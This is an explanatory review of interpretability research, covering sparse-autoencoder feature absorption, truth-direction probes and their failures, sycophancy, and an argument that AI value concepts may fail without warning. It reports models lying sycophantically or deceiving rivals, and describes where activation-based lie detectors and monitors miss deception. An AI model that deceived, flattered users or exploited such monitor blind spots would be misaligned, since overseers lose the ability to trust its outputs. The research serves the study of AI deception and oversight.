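| Alphabet (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (two English versions) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| All three (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| All three and the meaning | 0.13 |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that some features track meaning. Karne then took features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian and had a label describing its content. In a late layer, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of the reworded English sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

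Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian, which may exaggerate the gap between English and Serbian but doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet. The failures increase as the likely amount of training text falls. English makes up 40 to 45% of recent web pages, Russian 6 to 7% and Serbian under 0.3%, and Cyrillic is the less common Serbian alphabet. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that image classifiers were less invariant on rarer characters.

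### Feature splitting and absorption

A feature can stay inactive even when the network has detected the concept, because sparse autoencoders can miss things that the network represents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains one way this happens. The paper tests whether features in small language models identify the first letter of a word.

In some cases, several narrower features replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless, because the two features together cover the concept of starting with that letter.

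Feature absorption is harder to notice. A broad feature appears to cover a whole concept but does not activate in particular cases, because a narrower feature represents the concept there instead. In Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was fairly accurate, but it did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

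A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and d the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The network represents "sun" as s and "short" as s + d. An autoencoder with two features can reconstruct both words perfectly in either of these ways:

| Solution | Feature directions | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" | Total |
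|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s and d | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| Absorption | s and (s + d)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 2.41 |

Training penalises the total activation, so it favours the second solution. In that solution, the first feature can compute max(0, s · x − d · x), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The network's own representation of "short" contains s in full under both solutions.

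Measurements on the real features fit this account. Feature 1085 points only slightly along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other feature did. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

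Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in those with more features or stronger sparsity. Absorption can also work in the other direction. *HiPACE* (2026) studies when a single "fruit" feature replaces separate ones for apple, banana and pear. If k of the separate features are active and each adds a detail of size α, dropping the details increases the error by α²k but reduces the penalty by λ(k − 1), where λ is the penalty's weight. The single feature therefore gives a lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to avoid such problems by building the hierarchy of concepts into the autoencoder.

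### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously, so describing them as a list of separate features is misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a colour. The activations lay along smooth curves or surfaces, including the already known circle for days of the week. Gradually moving the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model uses this structure.

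The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues tested mostly represented a curve with many overlapping features, each active on part of it, although an autoencoder could in principle use a few features that are all active along the whole curve. When the curve represented calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit, firing once every ten years. The network's own representation is continuous, as it was for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, even though these features look like case-specific detectors.

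This also helps explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, because it can push the activations off the curve instead of along it. The same analysis grouped features for political bias into one such structure, so curves are not limited to physical quantities. But languages have no obvious continuous order, so curves probably do not explain the gaps in Serbian.

### Whether a gap is in the network or the autoencoder

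For "short", the gap is clearly in the autoencoder, because a linear probe on the model's activations detects that the word starts with S, and the model can name the letter. Artificial data supports the same conclusion more generally, because the researcher knows every true feature in advance. Chanin and colleagues built data from four features, and an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, although nothing was missing from the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extends this approach to a large benchmark with overlapping and hierarchical features.

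A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately without finding the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variation in artificial data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests.

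Other gaps must be in the network, because they appear in its answers, which don't involve an autoencoder. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question requiring several facts in English but fail on the same question in another language. The model may still have the facts but be unable to retrieve them when asked in the other language, which would fit the weak routes that Harrasse and colleagues found.

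When a feature does not activate on a case it should cover, two further tests help locate the problem. Researchers can train a probe on other cases and see whether it detects the concept in this one, and they can check the model's behaviour.

| Does the probe detect the concept? | Does the model behave correctly? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The autoencoder has a gap, as with "short" |
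| Yes | No | The network has the information but does not use it properly |
| No | Yes | The network represents this case in a different way |
| No | No | The network does not connect this case to the concept |

Karne's results do not yet have a single explanation. The features could be inactive on Serbian Cyrillic because Gemma represents rare text poorly, or because the autoencoder saw too little of it to learn the right features. Karne also notes that a more general feature may activate instead. The model might then still recognize that the sentence is about a skier, even though the "Olympic athletes" feature is inactive.

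## Truth in language models: general and domain-specific directions

Researchers have studied truth more closely than any other abstract concept inside language models. The work has a practical use, since a direction that separates true statements from false ones might show when a model is lying. Truth is also easy to test, because experimenters can label thousands of statements like "Paris is in France" and vary the subject, wording or grammar without any doubt about the labels. Moral concepts also cover cases that look nothing alike, but people disagree about many of the labels. If probes for truth fail on unfamiliar cases, probes for cruelty or fairness may well fail too.

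In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then representing whether the earlier statements are true helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction, a delay similar to that in networks learning modular addition.

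### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama 2 models' representations of simple statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate at telling whether a statement gave the right English meaning of a Spanish word. The two subjects have very little in common, so the probes seemed to have found a general representation of truth.

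Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) were more sceptical in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt an earlier kind of probe and trained it on plain statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. It was about 82% accurate on statements about scientific facts, a subject it had not been trained on. When these statements contained "not", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that usually accompanies truth.

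Directions that separate true from false statements may partly reflect how likely the text is, but likelihood cannot be the whole explanation. For plain statements about cities, the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement correlated strongly with its truth (0.85). For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these detected truth poorly, doing worse than chance on some of the data.

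Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models use two directions. In their account, the activations for a statement are roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and t_P is a polarity-dependent direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

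| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence mentions France, whether or not the sentence is true. So t_P may simply track whether the two names belong together, a feature Marks and Tegmark had suggested models might represent. In plain statements τ and τp are always equal, so a probe must be trained on both plain and negated statements to separate the two directions.

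The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios. In *Social Priors* (2026), the general direction scored an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements in each of 15 models. However, at a 1% false positive rate, it detected only half of the positive cases in the median model.

### How the direction changes from layer to layer

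The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained separate probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

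The formula above shows how this can happen. True and false plain statements differ along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. Suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles and have squared lengths G and P. A probe that points along the first combination then separates the negated statements by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = G − P.

If G is larger, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If P is larger, it ranks them backwards.

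Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained, which gives a rough estimate of G and P. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1, so G − P is about −0.28 and the probe should fail as it did. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was falling. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction account describes a transition between the earlier and later layers.

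Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same sequence in Llama 2 13B. In its early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for plain statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Increasing the model's size had a similar effect. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

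### Comparison with the dog-head circuit

This sequence resembles the one in InceptionV1, where early units detect a dog facing one way and later units detect a dog facing either way. A network could compute truth with a union over cases. One feature would detect matching names in a plain sentence, another would detect mismatched names in a negated sentence, and either would excite a later truth feature.

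The logic is also similar. A statement in the table is false when exactly one of two things holds: the names do not match, or the sentence contains "not". This is an XOR, the operation that Olah and colleagues compared with the dog-head circuit. With m = 1 for a mismatch and n = 1 for a negation, a network could compute falsehood as

max(0, m − n) + max(0, n − m).

The first term responds only to false plain sentences and the second only to false negated ones. But the network could instead compute m + n − 2 max(0, m + n − 1), which gives the same answers without a detector for each case. Poulis and colleagues used probes and did not trace the weights, so their results cannot show which design the network uses.

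A detector for left-facing heads mostly stays inactive when a dog faces right, but a probe on the early layers confidently misclassifies negated sentences. The early direction seems to represent a different property that coincides with truth in sentences without "not". The probe's kind of failure is more dangerous in a monitor, because nothing in the output marks the answer as wrong.

### Counting, arithmetic and changed instructions

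In the same experiments, probes worked well on facts that the model could recall but much less well, even in late layers, on statements that it had to work out.

One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on lists of that length but scored 0.57 on lists of five. With two cities, the model doesn't have to count, because it can check that both are in the country. Performance dropped once the lists contained three cities.

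Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and even worse on three-step sums, and probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some probes may have failed because the model had not worked out the sum and there was no truth value to find. The harder statements were also longer, and all four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

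Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the probe directions even for simple recalled facts almost perpendicular to the earlier ones. Several wordings of the question produced similar directions, but leaving out "Answer:" largely removed this change. The question also improved some transfer. Probes trained on two-step sums generalised weakly to simple facts without it, but scored 0.96 with it. The direction apparently depends on whether the model is about to judge a statement or is only reading it.

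### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of subjects, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
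| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A description of an act, with a correct verdict on whether it is wrong |

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user, they counted this as a lie. The control cases had the same biography and question, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

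The second kind was expectation-inverted lying. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but on both kinds of lying their AUROC was about 0.55, hardly better than chance. Probes trained on either kind of lying also failed on the five kinds of truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored 0.28. However, a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, so two domains can share a direction even when probes trained on one fail on the other. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, from ones that work in every domain tested to ones that work in only one.

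In the ethical examples, the experimenters wrote "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" as the model's reply to each description, and the probe had to classify whether that verdict was correct. Good transfer from facts to ethics therefore suggests that the model represents correct and incorrect verdicts similarly in the two areas, but it does not show that the model represents wrongness itself along the truth direction.

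Good transfer can also come from how experimenters present the statements. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies in a small model transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but Nyoma warns that the probe may have detected a template that all the lies shared. Ying and colleagues likewise used one prompt, which asked the model for a fact, for four of their five kinds of truth. The ethical statements had a different format, so the prompt alone is unlikely to explain the transfer to them.

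### Why a truth probe can give reversed answers

The low score of the expectation-inverted probe partly follows from the labels. The expectation-inverted data labels true statements as lies, so a probe that learned to detect literal truth would learn it with the sign reversed. If this happened to some extent, we would expect a score below 0.5 on ordinary facts. The jointly trained probe cannot be tracking literal truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in one context and as lies in another.

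Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the expected answer is exactly one minus its AUROC for truth.

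In a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals every time, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. This shows that the information was still there, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide or discard it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

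A probe's high score on familiar kinds of data does not show whether it will work on other kinds. In a Llama model, two probes both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is simple enough that a probe might recover the secret number just by reading a copy of it from the prompt. In a harder version, a Gemma model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was detecting something the model had computed.

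Jayabahu compares this with the polarity result. A probe trained on plain statements cannot separate truth from association, and one trained on cooperative conversations cannot separate truth from the expected answer. Adding training cases where the two differ solves the problem for that pair, but someone has to think of the right pair first.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ying and colleagues tested whether the geometry of two probes explains how well one works in the other's domain. The ordinary cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. The probes' cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where a probe from one domain worked very well in the other.

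The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight. In these experiments the activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100. Two probes can disagree completely about the other dimensions and still give almost the same scores. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension according to how much the test data varies along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

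where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

If two neurons vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because they differ only in the sign of their weight on the second neuron, which hardly varies.

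The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe should do well to the extent that its scores correlate with the first probe's.

In a linear fit across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It therefore describes well why transfer succeeds or fails, but it is less useful for predicting failures in a new domain, because computing it requires a probe already trained there. The result also undermines the argument that a low ordinary cosine between two truth directions shows separate notions of truth, since such directions can still give very similar answers.

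### What remains after erasing a direction

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues used concept erasure, which removes from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to detect a concept. Their first method trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and trains a new probe on what is left:

h′ = h − (w · h)w,

where w has length 1. Repeating this gives a series of directions at right angles to one another.

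They first did this with all the domains together. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across domains. They then removed these general directions and others that only some domains shared, and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes still worked in their own domains but were mostly near chance elsewhere. So the activations contain both general and domain-specific directions, though an ordinary probe may mix them.

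A second method, LEACE, erased one kind of truth at a time. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance, while newly trained probes for the other kinds remained perfect in their own domains. Some of these new probes still transferred to certain domains but failed in others, depending on which kind of truth LEACE had erased.

Overlapping directions would explain this. Suppose geography and logic share one direction, logic and ethics a second, and geography and ethics a third. Erasing everything that reveals truth in ethics removes the second and third directions, but probes can still transfer between geography and logic through the first. If all three subjects relied on a single direction, erasing it for ethics would have erased it for geography and logic too.

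Ying and colleagues made this idea into a model. If w_{A,c} is how heavily a probe for domain A relies on directions shared by a group of domains c, then its performance above chance on domain B is roughly

P(A, B) ≈ Σ w_{A,c}, summed over every group c that contains both A and B.

Erasing a domain removes the directions of every group that contains it. When the researchers fitted this model to their results, directions shared by three to six domains received the most weight. The fit penalised the total number of directions, which favours shared ones because one direction can serve several domains. This penalty may partly explain why domain-specific directions played a small role. The evidence against a single truth direction is stronger, because the other kinds of truth survived each erasure.

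In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) found across 16 models that the direction for "is true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "is false", so truth and falsehood may not lie on a single line.

### Detecting truth and steering towards it

Ying and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect what a model says. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was

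log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

They added each direction to the activations and recorded how the measure changed. Domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These small effects multiplied the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 1.05 and 0.93, and mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answer. The directions that raised the measure did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

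Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. Such a superposition is quite possible. Suppose three domains each have their own truth direction, at right angles to the others. Adding the three and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a direction that separates true from false in every domain, with about 58% of the original signal in each. A probe could find this direction even if nothing in the network used it. After a reader pointed out that such a combination might fail on new kinds of data, Bürger and colleagues accepted in an online discussion that they could not rule out something similar for t_G.

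The second half does not explain the harm. When steering is weak, the effects of combined directions should roughly add up, so a mixture of mostly helpful directions should help unless it contains enough of a harmful one. Using this experiment as a test is also a problem, because the procedure removed the general direction before finding the specific ones. These specific directions are therefore at right angles to the general one, and no combination of them could produce it.

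Ying and colleagues' other explanation is that the evaluation favoured factual directions. All the questions tested factual recall, and many of the specific directions came from sets of facts. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic from honest answers, which is irrelevant when no user is applying pressure. The direction specific to sycophancy harmed performance even more than the general one, which fits this explanation better than superposition alone. A fairer test would use the same directions to steer the model on questions where a user pushes for a wrong answer. If the general direction helped there, the choice of questions would explain much of the result.

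How well a direction steers a model also depends on how researchers find it. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, with the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. The two methods produced similarly accurate probes. Marks and Tegmark then used the directions to steer Llama 2 13B to treat false statements as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. With training data from plain and negated statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.33 and the difference of averages scored 0.85. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression for their probes, which may help explain why the effects they found were small, but not why the general and specific directions had opposite effects.

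A direction can also steer well while detecting truth badly. In the same experiment, the difference of averages between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, probably because the true statements in that test were also the likely ones. Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in the secret-number game with one Gemma model. The probe trained on both allies and rivals was a much better detector, but when the secret number was 1, steering with its direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. Steering with the worse detector's direction moved it between 16% and 93%. So we can't reliably infer which direction a model relies on from probe accuracy, or what a direction represents from its strong effect on behaviour.

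### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions. They trained probes on every kind of truth except the ethical one and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 for the 70B chat model and 0.59 for the 8B chat model. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood in the models' representations, although the base models' scores were already fairly weak.

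Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The shift and the increased sycophancy occur together, but nobody has reversed the shift to see whether the sycophancy also changes.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) presents evidence that sycophancy still has much in common with other falsehoods. Attention in a transformer is divided among separate units called heads. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models twice, first by how strongly they responded to false statements and then by how strongly they responded to users with mistaken beliefs. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements. Probes trained on sycophancy also detected false statements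 with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in the smallest.

The two papers measure different things. Pandey compared activations, recorded before the model answered, between prompts in which the user was right and prompts in which the user was wrong. That probe detects a factual error in the user's claim, whereas Ying and colleagues' probe has to detect that the model has abandoned its own earlier answer. It is unsurprising that Pandey's probe transfers better to factual statements. A model could represent a user's mistake in much the same way as any other falsehood and still represent abandoning its own answer differently.

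Training can also change the behaviour while leaving the shared heads in place. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which differ only in post-training, sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap between the heads changed little. In *Did You Lie?*, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse when the lying came from training. Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception, because some models can mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

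Pandey's results on opinions come closest to questions of value. When a user stated an opinion with no factual answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, the model's agreement involved many of the same heads as factual sycophancy. But the direction for agreeing with an opinion was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in every model tested. This is only moderate evidence that the models treat opinion agreement and factual correctness separately, because the ordinary cosine can be low even when two probes really agree. It does mean that shared heads are not enough to show that a model represents two kinds of judgement in the same way.

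## The argument from vision to values, premise by premise

A probe for truth can work across several subjects and then fail, or give reversed answers, on a kind of data missing from its training. A model's representations of cruelty, fairness or a user's wishes might fail in the same way. The argument for expecting this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks often build an invariant concept by combining the cases that appeared in their training.
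2. A concept built this way can fail on a case that the training did not cover.
3. Networks learn value concepts through similar training, from a finite range of contexts.
4. Capable AI systems will meet contexts outside that range, or create them.
5. So their value representations may fail there, perhaps without warning.

Different people have argued for different parts of this, and some of them reject the conclusion.

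### Who has argued for each step

The evidence for premise 1 comes from vision, especially the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found. That evidence covers few networks and mostly simple features, so it doesn't support the word "often". Premise 2 has better support, since networks trained on a digit at every angle but one did much worse at the missing angle.

Beren, a blogger who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, makes a claim close to premise 3, that networks learn value concepts through similar training. He thinks human values are mainly concepts expressed in language, and that the brain learns them as it learns to see, by predicting its input. He expects a model trained on much the same text to form much the same concepts. He also says that when two ideas often occur together, the brain represents them close together, so approval of one can spread to the other even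 if they are logically unrelated. He thinks almost all propaganda works this way.

The philosopher Paul Churchland had already compared moral judgement with vision. *An alternative account of moral skill* uses the way a population of neurons recognises the emotion in a face to explain how a brain could process a moral situation quickly. Churchland argues that no living creature could search a huge stock of moral rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time. In *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, he observes that people who disagree about abortion compare the early fetus with competing moral prototypes instead of deducing a verdict from rules. If moral judgement works by likeness to prototypes, we should expect mistakes in cases that resemble none of them. Churchland is explaining human moral knowledge, not warning about machines.

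AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues for premise 4 in *Value generalisation theory of change*. Future AI systems may have to decide how to treat things that don't fit clearly into today's moral categories, such as copies of human minds running on computers, or mixtures of people and language models. They may also create unusual situations, because a system searching for the best way to reach a goal will find odd cases where it can score well without achieving what people wanted.

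This kind of search makes a system more likely to consider a harmful plan whose harm its value representation misses. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful in this way. If the system acts on the first plan it generates, the risk is 0.1%. If it compares 1,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one is harmful in this way is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system may well select that plan, since ignoring a constraint often makes a goal easier to reach.

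Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a conclusion similar to 5 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Carlsmith's summary in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, they expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that earn high reward in training but lead to catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs. Their claim is about what an AI system wants, whereas 5 is about what it represents. Carlsmith uses a comparison between AI motives and image classifiers to argue for less pessimism.

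The conclusion could be true even if premise 1 were false. A network that recognised cruelty from a loose collection of cues might also fail in an unfamiliar setting. But premise 1 affects what kind of failure to expect. If several detectors feed a concept of cruelty and none of them covers a new case, the output is zero, the same as for a harmless act, so an overseer would have no sign that the concept had failed.

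### What it means for a value to be invariant

A dog classifier can safely ignore rotation because rotating a photograph never turns a dog into a cat, but a change of context can change what is right. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) give the example of someone who breaks a promise. We judge this to be wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

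A good representation of right and wrong must therefore respond to each new fact. But parts of it may stay constant, such as a fixed weight for each fact. If the broken promise counts for −1, the life saved for +10 and the lives lost for −30, the running totals are −1, +9 and −21. The verdict goes from wrong to right and back to wrong while the weights stay the same.

Levine observes in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* that moral philosophers nearly always look for this second kind of constancy. We may not know whether a complicated case of adultery was wrong, but we think we know whether deceit, love and broken promises each count for or against it. On this view, a network needs invariant representations of deceit and promise-breaking, plus a way to combine them that changes with the facts of the case.

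### A false statement in four settings

Consider four people or systems that each say something they know to be false.

| Setting | Statement | Has the listener agreed to deception? | Does the listener rely on it? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker game | A player with no kings claims to have two | Yes | At their own risk | Acceptable |
| Dinner | A guest who disliked the meal calls it delicious | No, though many hosts half expect it | A little | People disagree |
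| Court | A witness under oath says she was at home when she wasn't | No | Yes, and someone may go to prison | Wrong |
| Chatbot | A model praises a bad business plan to please its user | No | Yes, perhaps with their savings | Wrong |

Many differences between such cases are nuisance variation. It should not matter whether the witness speaks English or Serbian or appears in person or by video, or whether the guest ate soup or fish. Other differences are morally relevant, such as whether the listener has agreed to deception, how much they rely on the statement, and what they stand to lose. People disagree about whether some other differences matter. One person may hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than a dinner guest because it talks to millions of people, while another may think kindness excuses both.

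The difficulty is that relevant and irrelevant features tend to occur together. In most examples of acceptable bluffing, there are cards on the table. A network could learn that cards excuse a false statement, or that the listener's agreement does, and both rules fit the familiar cases:

| Case | Cards? | Agreement? | If cards excuse it | If agreement excuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: bluffing at poker | Yes | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
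| Familiar: lying under oath | No | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| New: lying at the poker table about having paid for one's chips | Yes | No | Acceptable | Wrong |
| New: bluffing in a party game without cards | No | Yes | Wrong | Acceptable |

A network that learned the rule about cards would classify the harmless party game as wrong because its concept of a bluff is not invariant enough. It would also classify the cheat who hasn't paid as acceptable, because the same concept is too invariant to separate fraud from bluffing.

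Making a concept more invariant is therefore not always an improvement. A perfect detector of false statements would respond equally in all four settings of the first table, so it couldn't distinguish a bluff from perjury. In the experiments on sycophantic lying, a probe's failure to detect the lies is a defect if the probe is meant to detect falsehood. If it is meant to detect wrongful deception, it should treat some false statements differently from others, and researchers have to decide which ones before they can score it.

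### Whether there is an invariant core to find

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that even the weights are constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his view with a funny remark. The remark's humour can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a "defeater", which cancels the reason entirely. An appreciative audience is an "enabler", because without one the humour would not be a reason to make the remark. A gloomy mood that needs lifting can strengthen the reason.

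Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. Atomists can write the verdict on a case as a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, where each xᵢ is a fact of the case and wᵢ is its weight, which never changes sign. According to holists, each wᵢ depends on the other facts, so the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

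Dancy also defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. If he is right, the argument from vision to values seems to start from a false comparison. A dog is a single thing that looks different from different sides, but there may be no single thing that all cases of wrongness have in common. If so, a network that learned wrongness case by case would be representing morality accurately.

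Holism does not by itself rule out principles, because enablers and defeaters might operate in regular ways. In the poker example, a single enabler, the listener's agreement, decides whether a false statement is acceptable. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly suggest that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which do not include a game in which deception is part of the fun.

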